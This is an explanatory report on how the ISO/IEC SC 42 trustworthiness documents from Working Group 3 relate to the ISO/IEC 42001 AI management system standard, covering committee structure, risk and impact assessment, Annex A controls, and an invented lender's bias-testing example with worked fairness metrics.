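# How the SC 42 trustworthiness standards relate to the ISO/IEC 42001 AI management system

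## Which SC 42 working group writes which AI standards?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its development, provision or use of AI. A company can ask an independent body to audit it against the standard and, if it passes, can advertise the certificate. SC 42, the committee behind 42001, also publishes a larger number of documents on the trustworthiness of AI systems, which is their ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations. These documents cover topics including risk, bias, robustness, transparency and human oversight, and most give advice. Different working groups write 42001 and the trustworthiness documents, on different timetables.

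The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva that develops international standards and has members from more than 170 countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops standards for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017, the US standards institute ANSI is its secretariat, and Wael William Diab is its chair until the end of 2027. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating countries, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way.

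### Requirements, guidance and document types

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The best-known ones, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, require an organisation to have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, check results and correct problems, but they do not specify its products. ISO/IEC 42001 covers "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" such a system for AI in an organisation of any size, according to the scope reproduced in the standards distributor iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

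ISO and IEC reserve the word "shall" for requirements, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" and "can" mark guidance, which it may follow, adapt or ignore. For example, if a standard said "the organisation shall keep a record of every AI risk assessment", an auditor could ask for the records, and a company that had none would fail on that point. If the sentence used "should" instead, a company that decided against keeping records would not fail for that reason. A requirement can still be too vague to audit consistently. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had met the requirement "the organisation shall act responsibly".

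SC 42's documents come in three types. An International Standard is a text that the national bodies have agreed to make a standard. A Technical Specification (TS) deals with a subject that is still developing. For example, DIN, the German standards body, lists TS 8200, on keeping automated AI systems controllable, as a "pre-standard" in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A Technical Report (TR) only provides information.

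A document's type does not determine whether it sets requirements or only gives guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on AI system impact assessment, are both full International Standards, but according to their scopes they provide only guidance. A Technical Specification on testing AI systems provides "requirements and guidance", according to iTeh. ISO/IEC 42001 is an International Standard like 23894, but only 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can audit against.

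### The division of labour

SC 42 has five working groups (WGs) of its own. It also shares joint working groups (JWGs) with other committees whose subjects touch on AI, and six JWGs were active in September 2025. The table draws on the committee's 2025 plan, the previous year's plan (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan*, 2024), and the committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Group | Field | Main documents and projects | Convenors |
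|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundations | 22989 (terminology), 23053 (framework for machine learning), 42001 (management system), 42005 (impact assessment), 42006 (rules for certification bodies) | Marta Janczarski (Ireland) |
| WG 2 | Data | 5259 series (data quality), 24668 (big data analytics) | David Boyd (US) |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | 23894 (risk management) and twelve others, listed further below | David Filip (Ireland) |
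| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | TR 24030 (use cases), 5338 (life cycle), 5339 (applications) | Nobuhiro Hosokawa (Japan) |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | TR 24372 (overview of methods), 5392 (knowledge engineering), TS 4213 (performance measurement) | Ning Sun (China) |
| JWG 1, with SC 40 (IT governance) | Governance | 38507 | Disbanded April 2022, work complete |
| JWG 2, with SC 7 (software engineering) | Testing | 42119 series | Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid (UK) |
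| JWG 3, with ISO/TC 215 | Health informatics | TR 18988, 22989-2 | Shusaku Tsumoto (Japan) |
| JWG 4, with IEC SC 65A | Functional safety | TS 22440 series | Riccardo Mariani (Italy) |
| JWG 5, with ISO/TC 37 | Natural language processing | 23281, 23282 | Lauriane Aufrant (France), Avashlin Moodley (South Africa) |
| JWG 6, with ISO's conformity assessment committee, CASCO | Conformity assessment schemes | 42007 | Martina Paul (Switzerland), Graeme Drake (Australia) |
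| JWG 7, with ISO/TC 68 | Financial systems | None published by September 2025 | Aditya Mohan (Ireland), Jim Northey (US) |

WG 1 wrote the management system standard, 42001, as well as 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, and 42006, the rules for bodies that certify against 42001. The committee's 2024 plan lists 42005 next to 42001 as WG 1 work, although impact assessment, a central process in 42001, could plausibly have gone to the trustworthiness group. The 2025 plan lists both 42005 and 42006 under "Foundational", which is WG 1's field, and DIN (2026) explicitly names WG 1 for 42006.

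WG 1 mostly writes about organisations and WG 3 about the properties of AI systems. The main exception is WG 3's 23894, which describes how an organisation manages risk and would fit in WG 1. Some people also work in more than one group. Peter Deussen of Germany edited 23894 for WG 3 and then 42005 for WG 1, and Adam Leon Smith edited WG 3's documents on bias while convening the joint group on testing.

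### How the two lines of work began

The trustworthiness work is older. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 set up one working group, on foundations, and three study groups, including one on trustworthiness led by David Filip. In October 2018, at a meeting in Sunnyvale, California, SC 42 gave this subject to a new working group, WG 3. It also approved WG 3's first projects, all Technical Reports: an overview of trustworthiness (24028), bias (24027) and the robustness of neural networks (24029-1). At the same meeting, SC 42 discussed a German proposal on risk assessment and moved it towards a ballot. That proposal very probably became 23894, which had a German editor by October 2019.

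The management system came a year behind. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records three steps:

- In October 2019, in Tokyo, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard.
- In April 2020 it approved a justification study, the case that a new management system standard has to make before drafting can start.
- In October 2020 it approved the project plan for 42001 and gave the project to WG 1, whose convenor was then Paul Cotton of Canada.

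The October 2020 meeting also approved plans for three parts of WG 2's data quality series, WG 3's quality model for AI systems (25059) and WG 4's life cycle standard (5338). The committee was thus developing the management system standard and many of the related technical standards at the same time, in separate working groups.

WG 3 had published seven documents by the time ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, including its risk guidance that February. ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore draw on finished texts on risk, bias and robustness, but not on explainability, human oversight or how to treat bias.

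### WG 3's documents in late 2026

The *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* to the October 2024 plenary (Filip, 2024) lists ten publications, and three more have followed. The specification on treating unwanted bias (TS 12791) was published in October 2024, after a second draft ballot passed by 28 votes to 1 with 11 abstentions. The explainability specification (TS 6254) followed in September 2025. The transparency taxonomy (12792) is not on the committee's September 2025 publication list, but it was on sale at iTeh by April 2026.

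| Type | WG 3 publications |
|---|---|
| International Standard | 23894:2023 (risk management), 24029-2:2023 (formal methods for the robustness of neural networks), 25059:2023 (quality model), 12792 (transparency taxonomy) |
| Technical Specification | 25058:2024 (quality evaluation), 8200:2024 (controllability), 12791:2024 (treatment of unwanted bias), 6254:2025 (explainability) |
| Technical Report | 24028:2020 (overview of trustworthiness), 24027:2021 (bias), 24029-1:2021 (overview of the robustness of neural networks), 24368:2022 (ethical and societal concerns), 5469:2024 (functional safety) |

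Five of the thirteen documents are reports, which cannot contain requirements. Going by their scope texts, the four International Standards give guidance on risk, a methodology for proving robustness properties, a quality model with a vocabulary, and a taxonomy of information. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, none of them lists duties for a company.

Several drafts are in progress, but the list grows slowly because each project has to pass through a series of stages. It starts as a preliminary item, becomes a full project if the national bodies approve it in a ballot, and then goes through working drafts and a committee draft. A document intended as an International Standard then goes to another vote as a Draft International Standard. WG 3 held 41 teleconferences between April and October 2024 to advance its projects.

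The draft that matters most for users of 42001 is probably 42105, which will give guidance on human oversight. WG 3 began it in August 2023 as an extension of TS 8200. A twelve-week ballot on it opened on 24 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). The German project page still listed it as a draft in May 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025).

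Other projects revise or extend earlier documents. A second edition of the quality model 25059 will add a model for AI services. In *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 extended the timetables for this edition, now due on 1 September 2026, and for 25029, on AI systems that nudge people's behaviour, now due in April 2027. WG 3 has also been revising 25058 since July 2025, according to DIN's project page, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*. The new project number has no "TS" in it, which suggests that WG 3 wants to promote the document to an International Standard. A third part of the robustness series, on statistical methods, was moving slowly in 2024, when two project meetings did not take place because nobody had contributed anything.

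These target dates may slip. WG 3 planned to publish TS 6254 in December 2023 but was 21 months late. It also planned to publish a report on benchmarking quality characteristics (TR 42106) and guidance on ethical and societal concerns (TS 22443) in 2025, but neither was in iTeh's catalogue in April 2026.

WG 3 also drew up a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI, and the vote to launch it as a project passed by 23 to 6 with 11 abstentions. By September 2025 the committee listed "addressing risks in genAI" among its new areas of work. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to balloting a specification on reliability assessment, and Germany and the United Kingdom objected to balloting one with a template for documenting ethical implications, but both went to ballot. Filip also listed two subjects as still outstanding in 2024: safety in general, as opposed to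 functional safety, and the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks. WG 3 had a preliminary item on applying its robustness methodology to other AI algorithms, but the proposal to turn it into a full project needed more work.

### Coordination between the groups

A company that uses documents from several groups needs terms to have the same meaning in all of them, and WG 3 was not confident that they did. Under "Key Issues", Filip's report lists concepts and terms that needed coordination across projects and groups, including explainability, interpretability, transparency, automation, the engineering life cycle, and verification and validation. These terms are central to the field, and SC 42 had already published a terminology standard, 22989, in 2022.

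SC 42 responded at the same plenary by telling WG 1, which is responsible for 22989, to study the material on terminology and make recommendations by the April 2025 plenary. WG 1 is also to plan an expert review of 22989 a year and a half before ISO's regular review in 2027. The committee asked its manager to consider terminology training for project editors and to request a drafting tool that brings together the terms each standard imports. These steps are sensible, but they apply to future drafts and revisions, so the thirteen published documents keep their wording until someone revises them.

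SC 42 also needs to coordinate with a second trustworthiness group outside the subcommittee, JTC 1's own WG 13. The group dates from 2019 and keeps an inventory of trustworthiness work across JTC 1's subcommittees, with a heat map (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

Human oversight is the overlap between working groups that Filip's report names explicitly. WG 3 handles oversight, and WG 4 handles "human-machine teaming", meaning people and AI systems working together. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan could fall under either. WG 3 built 42105 from the technical idea of controllability. It also explored a separate document on the governance and management of oversight, which is closer to a management system. That proposal started from the governance standard 38507, but by the end of the meeting WG 3 judged that it needed more work. The plenary sent WG 4's proposal for a human-machine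 teaming framework to ballot with no objections, and WG 4's 2025 roadmap lists it among existing projects. The two groups are continuing their work in parallel.

The committee's roadmaps show further overlaps that Filip didn't list. In the 2024 plan, WG 1 was considering evaluation criteria and an evaluation methodology for "trustworthy AI systems", which seems close to WG 3's field, and WG 2 was discussing tests of training data for bias. WG 1's twelve-month plan for 2025 includes a "constellation", a mapping of the work that supports management systems, risk and governance. This would help anyone using 42001 alongside WG 3's documents.

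WG 3's last problem is the kind of document it produces. Filip's report calls for standards with verifiable requirements that could serve as harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to conform with the law it covers. Guidance is poorly suited to that role. The European standards bodies are drafting their own text on human oversight, which will contain requirements as well as guidance, according to its project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A company that sells AI in Europe may therefore end up with two standards on human oversight, since WG 3's guidance, which it is free to ignore, would exist alongside a European standard with requirements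 that an assessor can check.

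## How does ISO/IEC 42001 refer to the risk and trustworthiness documents?

The only document ISO/IEC 42001 lists under "Normative references", the heading for documents whose content becomes part of the citing standard's requirements, is ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's terminology standard from WG 1. WG 3's documents appear only in notes, guidance, an informative annex and the bibliography. These references are informative, so an organisation can use the documents for help, but an auditor cannot fail it for ignoring them. Readers can check the wording in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts 42001 without changes.

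WG 1 seems to have wanted this freedom. According to the introduction, organisations can build processes such as risk management from established frameworks, other standards and their own experience. A company could base its risk process on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also in the bibliography, without using WG 3's risk guidance, 23894. The two documents overlap a good deal, and NIST has published a crosswalk that lists the clauses of 23894 under the functions of its framework, such as "govern" and "map".

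### Five documents in eight places

ISO/IEC 42001 cites five WG 3 documents. Clause numbers that start with a letter belong to the annexes.

| WG 3 document | Place in 42001 | Subject of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 23894 (risk management) | 6.1.1, note 1 | How much risk, and of what type, to accept (together with 38507, on governance) |
| 23894 | 6.1.1, note 3 | How to implement risk management |
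| 23894 | B.5.2, note | Analysing impacts on the organisation, individuals and societies as part of risk management |
| 23894 | C.1 | More detail on objectives and risk sources |
| TR 24368 (ethical and societal concerns) | B.5.5, note | Overview of concerns, for assessing societal impacts |
| TR 24029-1 (robustness of neural networks) | B.6.2.4, note | Dealing with robustness in verification and validation |
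| 25059 (quality model) | B.6.2.6 | Defining performance criteria for a system in operation |
| TR 24027 (bias) | B.7.4 | Forms of bias in data |

The bibliography also lists all five, as items 14 to 17 and 19 of 29. The only references to them in the clauses that contain the requirements are in notes 1 and 3 to 6.1.1.

All eight references to WG 3's work are weakly worded. Information "is available" or "can be found" in a WG 3 document, and the quality model "can be used", but none of the references contains a "should". Annex B does use "should" for ISO 37002, a guideline on whistleblowing, and so recommends it more firmly than any of WG 3's work.

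WG 3 had published seven of the thirteen documents listed earlier when 42001 came out, and 42001 refers to all but two of them. It leaves out 24029-2, a specialised text on formal methods, and, more surprisingly, TR 24028, the 2020 overview of trustworthiness. The remaining six of the thirteen, including the specifications on explainability and the treatment of bias, came out too late to be included. ISO/IEC (2026) has since added a fourteenth, the delayed report on benchmarking (TR 42106).

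Lateness doesn't fully explain the gaps, though. ISO/IEC 42001 cites WG 2's data quality series, ISO/IEC 5259, although all five parts were still drafts at the time, and a footnote gives the stage of each. WG 1 could have cited WG 3's drafts on explainability and bias in the same way. Annex B mentions human oversight, controllability and explainability without naming any document about them.

### What counts as a risk

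ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any deviation from what was expected, good or bad. This is broader than the everyday meaning. If a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients by urgency, the risks include both the chance that the system sends a heart attack patient to the back of the queue and the chance that it shortens waiting times more than the hospital planned.

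Safety engineers usually work with a narrower definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety aspects in standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the shorter waiting times would not count. Under Note 5 to 6.1.1, an organisation should first adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and it may use its sector's definition, such as the one in Guide 51.

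This makes 42001 easier to use for companies that already have a safety process, such as medical device makers. But two certified companies can mean different things by "risk", and a customer who compares their risk assessments may not notice. WG 3 knew about the problem. A note in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), which is the text of 23894, warns that the competing definitions often cause confusion. The note doesn't settle which definition to use, and 23894 itself uses the broad one. The European draft described in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* starts instead from hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights.

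### The risk process, step by step

Clause 6 of 42001 requires an organisation, such as a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, to design its risk process, and clause 8 requires it to run that process.

The company begins by setting risk criteria (6.1.1). These have to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and support the later steps, but 42001 gives no thresholds, so the company chooses its own. For example, it might set the largest acceptable difference between the shares of men and women that its software shortlists at five percentage points, or at ten. If it has several AI systems, it determines risks for each one or for groups of them.

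Notes 1 and 3 point to 23894 at this step. What the company will find there is an adaptation of ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management. WG 3 kept the clause structure of ISO 31000 and added advice where AI makes a difference. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC simply refers back to the older text, so the company needs both documents. ISO 31000 has eight principles, and for three of them 23894 adds nothing. It has more to offer on the other five:

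- On involving stakeholders, it suggests that they can help define fairness criteria and find where a system needs human oversight.
- On change, it points out that some AI systems keep learning in use and that the law on AI is moving too.
- On information, it recommends that developers keep track of further uses of their systems, while warning that contracts or intellectual property can limit what they learn.
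- On human and cultural factors, it directs attention to the way a system interacts with existing social patterns, which can affect fairness, privacy or employment.
- On continual improvement, it recommends following new research and looking for risks that nobody had identified before.

It also adds to the list of outside circumstances a company should examine before setting criteria. The additions include AI-specific law, the ownership of training data supplied by third parties, and whether a system that keeps learning could stop the company from meeting its contracts.

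The company must next define a risk assessment method that can produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated (6.1.2). It identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives and estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It also estimates their likelihood, where applicable, and sets a level for each risk. It then compares these levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

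A company identifies risks by starting from its own objectives. If it has made accuracy an objective but not fairness, it could easily overlook the risk that its software ranks older applicants too low. ISO/IEC 23894 is most useful for this step. About three of its nine pages on the risk process cover identification, and two annexes list objectives and risk sources that a company can work through.

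For each risk that needs treatment, the company chooses how to treat it and determines the necessary controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk (6.1.3). It compares these with the reference controls in Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing, considers the guidance in Annex B, and draws up a statement of applicability and a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risks. ISO/IEC 23894 has about a page on choosing treatment options and preparing plans, but no catalogue of controls. The two standards complement each other fairly well, since 23894 is stronger on finding risks and 42001 is stronger on measures against them.

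The AI system impact assessment (6.1.4) covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies. It includes foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the company would have to consider that an employer might use the ranking software to choose whom to dismiss. Clause 6.1.4 also requires the company to consider the results in its risk assessment, although a note to 6.1.2 mentions only that it "can" use them there. This requirement partly makes up for a poor choice of objectives. Annex B cites 23894 on how to fit impact analysis into risk management. SC 42's guidance on impact assessment, 42005, was not yet out.

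Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require the company to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes, and to keep the results. The company must also check whether its risk treatments work and revise the treatment plan if they don't. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the length of the intervals. An annex of 23894 could help the company choose them, because it gives an example of how the steps of risk management fit the stages of an AI system's life.

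ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but a new impact assessment when they "are proposed to occur". Read literally, this wording requires a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment after an unplanned change, such as a shift in the kind of people who apply. The difference is probably a drafting slip, and a careful company would do both assessments.

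### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings, which run from AI policies to relations with suppliers and customers. Its introduction allows organisations to leave controls out and to design their own, although nearly all the controls are worded with "shall", for example that the organisation shall document the results of its impact assessments. A control becomes binding when the organisation determines that it needs it, because clause 8.1 then requires the organisation to implement it.

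The statement of applicability records these decisions. It lists the necessary controls and gives the company's reasons for including or excluding controls. A company can justify excluding a control because its risk assessment showed no need for it, or because no law or other outside requirement calls for it. A note to the definition goes further than clause 6.1.3 and requires the statement to reflect all identified risks, so an auditor could reasonably look for both the controls and the risks.

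A company that excludes a control may still have to do what the control describes. For example, control A.5.2 is a process for impact assessment, which clause 6.1.4 requires of every company. Similarly, clause 5.2 requires the AI policy described in control A.2.2.

Annex B gives guidance on each of the 38 controls. Its "normative" label can mislead, since the text uses "should" and "can" almost everywhere. (B.7.6 contains one "shall", where it repeats a control from Annex A.) A company has to consider the guidance but does "not have to document or justify" in the statement of applicability which parts it uses. It would therefore be hard for an auditor to prove that a company had failed to consider something.

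The main text of 42001 refers to four of the five WG 3 documents only through this annex. The report on bias, for instance, is cited very weakly, under "Other information" below guidance on data quality that a company can set aside without explanation.

### The same eighteen items in both standards

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists objectives and risk sources that an organisation can consider when it manages risk. ISO/IEC 23894 also lists both, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* reproduces its lists. The two standards use the same names for all eleven objectives and seven risk sources.

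| Item in both standards | Place in 42001 | Explanation in 42001, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | | |
| Accountability | C.2.1 | AI can change who answers for a decision |
| AI expertise | C.2.2 | Need for specialists from several disciplines |
| Availability and quality of training and test data | C.2.3 | Data to train a system and verify its behaviour |
| Environmental impact | C.2.4 | Can be positive or negative |
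| Fairness | C.2.5 | Automated decisions can treat people or groups unfairly |
| Maintainability | C.2.6 | Ability to correct defects and adapt the system |
| Privacy | C.2.7 | Harm from misuse or disclosure of personal data |
| Robustness | C.2.8 | Comparable performance on new data |
| Safety | C.2.9 | No danger to life, health, property or environment |
| Security | C.2.10 | New problems beyond classical information security |
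| Transparency and explainability | C.2.11 | Openness of organisation and system; understandable reasons for results |
| **Risk sources** | | |
| Complexity of environment | C.3.1 | Uncertain performance across many situations, as in driving |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | C.3.2 | Inability to inform interested parties properly |
| Level of automation | C.3.3 | Effects on safety, fairness or security |
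| Risk sources related to machine learning | C.3.4 | Poor data, flawed collection, data poisoning |
| System hardware issues | C.3.5 | Defective parts; moving models between systems |
| System life cycle issues | C.3.6 | Flaws from design through to decommissioning |
| Technology readiness | C.3.7 | Unknowns in new technology, complacency about old |

The matching names suggest that the lists were not written independently. Two groups working separately would be unlikely to both choose "Technology readiness", or to both list "AI expertise" as an objective alongside safety and privacy. The matching order is much weaker evidence, since all the lists are alphabetical.

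WG 1 almost certainly took the lists from WG 3. The AI Standards Hub (2023) dates the draft of 23894 to January 2022 and its publication to February 2023, ten months before 42001. Annex C also refers to 23894 for more detail, and 23894 has about six pages on these items, compared with three in 42001. Since the groups were drafting at the same time, some ideas may have gone from WG 1 to WG 3. The lists are still WG 3's largest visible contribution to 42001, but WG 1 put them in an informative annex, which sets no requirements.

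### Generative AI and revisions

Neither list has an item specific to generative AI. This is the main argument in WG 3's proposal for a guidance document on the subject, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). SAC, China's national standards body, formally proposed it, and the proposed project leader came from Alibaba. According to the proposal, 23894 lacks objectives and risk sources for generative AI, 42001 lacks controls for it, and no ISO standard identifies who is responsible for the risks.

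The proposal's criticism of 42001 is largely fair. 42001 doesn't mention hallucination, where a system makes up false statements, or attacks through a user's prompts, and the proposal covers both. There is some exaggeration, as you'd expect in a proposal that has to justify new work. Annex B of 42001 mentions deepfakes and suggests informing users when AI has created an image.

The 23 to 6 vote that Filip reported in October 2024 only allowed a formal ballot, which ISO/IEC opened on 30 October. The proposal passed, and WG 3 began the project, now called TS 25568, on 12 February 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*. ISO/IEC opened the committee draft ballot on 8 May 2026. The original plan scheduled that ballot for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. If the remaining stages take as long as planned, TS 25568 will be published in about October 2027. It will be a Technical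 Specification that gives guidance, and 42001 will not mention it unless WG 1 revises the text.

No such revision seems close. ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition, and ISO/IEC lists 23894 as published in February 2023, with no revision under way. ISO's regular five-year review of 22989, published in 2022, falls in 2027, and reviews of 23894 and 42001 would follow in 2028.

SC 42 is changing the terminology sooner. In 2024 it was working on an amendment to 22989 that defines generative AI, and DIN dates the start of a second amendment to October 2025. These changes may not apply to 42001 automatically, because 42001 cites 22989 by year and, under its own rules, only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. On a strict reading, 22989 as published in 2022 is therefore the only document that binds organisations through 42001.

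## How does a company use the two sets of documents together?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to decide how it will test its AI systems, and WG 3's documents describe measures and methods it can choose from. Control A.6.2.4, for example, covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. A company that needs this control must document its measures and set criteria for using them. Clause 9.1 requires every company to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results, but neither provision names a measure or a pass mark.

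Annex B gives more specific guidance on monitoring (B.6.2.6). In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, one example is a company that chooses the F1 score. For a system that flags fraudulent payments, this score combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags. The company then sets the score its system should reach. Annex B doesn't suggest a target, and it refers to TS 4213, a WG 5 document, for the score itself.

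WG 3 divides the work in the same way. The final draft of TS 12791, the specification on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC, 2024), leaves organisational management processes to 42001. It also recommends using 23894 for risk management and 25059 for quality measures that can differ between groups of people.

TS 12791 is unusual among WG 3's documents because its final draft contains dozens of "shall" provisions. 42001 never cites TS 12791, so it doesn't make those provisions binding, but a company can do so through its own policies. Clause 9.2.1 of 42001 requires internal audits to check the management system against the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's. If a company writes "we follow TS 12791" into its testing policy, its internal auditors should check that it does. A company would be safer adopting only the parts it can carry out.

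### Which documents fit which controls?

The table separates the documents that Annex B names for a control from those that only cover the same subject. The matches in the last column are inferences from the control's wording and the document's scope.

| Control in 42001 | What the company has to do | WG 3 documents named in 42001 | Other WG 3 documents that fit (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.2 Impact assessment process | Set up a process for assessing effects on people and societies | 23894 | None |
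| A.5.5 Societal impacts | Assess and document them | TR 24368 | None |
| A.6.1.3 Responsible development | Document its design and development processes | None | TS 8200, TS 12791 |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Document measures and set criteria for their use | TR 24029-1 | 24029-2, 25059, TS 25058, TR 24027, TS 12791, TS 6254 |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Document what the running system needs | 25059 | TS 25058, TS 12791 |
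| A.7.4 Data quality | Set requirements for data and meet them | TR 24027 | TS 12791 |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Decide what users need to know and provide it | None | 12792, TS 6254 |
| A.9.2 and A.9.3 Responsible use | Document processes and objectives for use | None | TS 8200, 42105 (draft) |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Make sure that supplies fit its approach to AI | None | TS 12791 |

Some of these inferences are stronger than others. The guidance on A.9.3 suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system, and 42105 is about that kind of oversight. The link between TS 6254 and A.8.2 is weaker, because a user can need to know a system's purpose and limits without needing an explanation of each result. TS 6254 may be more useful for A.6.2.4, where Annex B recommends evaluating whether people can adequately interpret the system's outputs.

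The final draft of TS 12791 requires data providers to disclose where their data came from, how they checked its quality and how they labelled it, subject to legal limits. A company that buys training data could copy these requirements into its supplier contracts.

### What the documents contain

**Bias.** TR 24027 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Bias in this sense can be harmless or even useful. The Slovenian edition, *kSIST-TP FprEN ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo, 2023), gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which doesn't matter as long as the car avoids both. The report traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions, and covers several ways to measure it. TS 12791 builds on the report and sets out what to do about bias at each stage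 of a system's life, from choosing data to retiring the system. It covers only classification, such as approving or rejecting a loan, and regression, such as predicting a price.

**Robustness and quality.** TR 24029-1 gives background on methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*. Its companion, 24029-2, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically, for example, that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter the system's answer.

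The quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, is a structured list of characteristics that a company can use to write its requirements and check them for gaps. The contents list of the 2023 edition includes robustness, transparency, functional correctness and user controllability (ISO/IEC, 2023). The guide *ISO 25059* explains user controllability as the degree to which a user can adequately intervene in the system's operation. TS 25058 adds a method for evaluating a system against the model (ISO/IEC, 2024). A company should record which edition of 25059 it used, because a second is on the way.

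**Transparency and explainability.** ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), contains a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. The taxonomy describes what each item means and how it matters to different stakeholders, according to DPS's *prSSH EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). A company could go through the items and decide which to give to users, customers and regulators. Judging by its title in Filip's report, TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for explaining machine learning models and AI systems.

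**Control and oversight.** The controllability framework in TS 8200 covers observing a system's state, transferring control and dealing with uncertainty during the transfer (ISO/IEC, 2024). For a self-driving car that hands control to its driver, for example, someone has to work out how long the handover takes and what the car does in the meantime. The draft of 42105 adds guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Until 42105 is published, a company has to rely on TS 8200 and the short passages on oversight in Annex B of 42001.

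### An invented example: a lender

A lender uses a model to approve or reject applications for personal loans. Both the company and its numbers are invented.

The lender starts with an impact assessment. Annex B of 42001 mentions loss of access to loans as a possible harm, and the lender finds that the model could wrongly turn down women more often than men. The lender can use 42005, WG 1's guidance on impact assessments, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in May. It covers when to carry out an assessment, how to document it and how to fit it into an AI management system.

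In its risk assessment, the lender rates this risk as high and decides to test for it. It chooses demographic parity, a measure in TR 24027 that compares the share of each group that the model approves. Before testing, the lender decides that the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one.

The lender's model does not use gender, but the lender still needs to know applicants' gender to run the test. The final draft of TS 12791 describes almost the same case, in which a credit-risk system can learn from data without gender while its developer keeps gender separately for bias testing. The lender would first have to check that local law allows it to collect this information.

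In the test, the model approves 3,000 of 6,000 men (50%) and 1,400 of 4,000 women (35%). The ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the model fails.

The result could change if the company used a different measure. Suppose that 3,500 of the men and 1,600 of the women would repay their loans, and that the model approves 2,800 of those men and 1,280 of those women. It also approves 200 men and 120 women who would not repay. The table applies the lender's minimum of 0.80 to three measures that TR 24027 names, using their usual definitions.

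| Measure | Who counts | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | Fail |
| Equality of opportunity | Applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Predictive equality | Applicants who would not repay | 8% | 5% | 0.63 | Fail |

A fourth measure, equalised odds, requires equal rates in each of the last two rows, so the model fails that as well. The lender can't satisfy every measure, because when the groups differ in the share who would repay, as they do here, no useful model can achieve exact demographic parity and exact equalised odds at once.

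There are reasonable arguments for different choices. Equality of opportunity fits the view that a loan decision should depend on whether the applicant will repay. But the lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so it has to estimate this. Demographic parity needs only the decisions, and it can reveal disadvantages carried over from the lender's past data. However, it ignores repayment, so a lender could pass by giving loans to people who can't afford them.

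A lender that picked its measure after seeing these results could choose equality of opportunity and pass without changing anything. The final draft of TS 12791 makes this harder, because it requires a company to set and justify its acceptance criteria before evaluating the system. It also requires the company to compare how correct the results are for each group, which approval rates alone can't show. The lender therefore sets a second limit in advance, under which no more than 12% of approved applicants in either group may default. The model meets this limit, with default rates of 6.7% for men and 8.6% for women.

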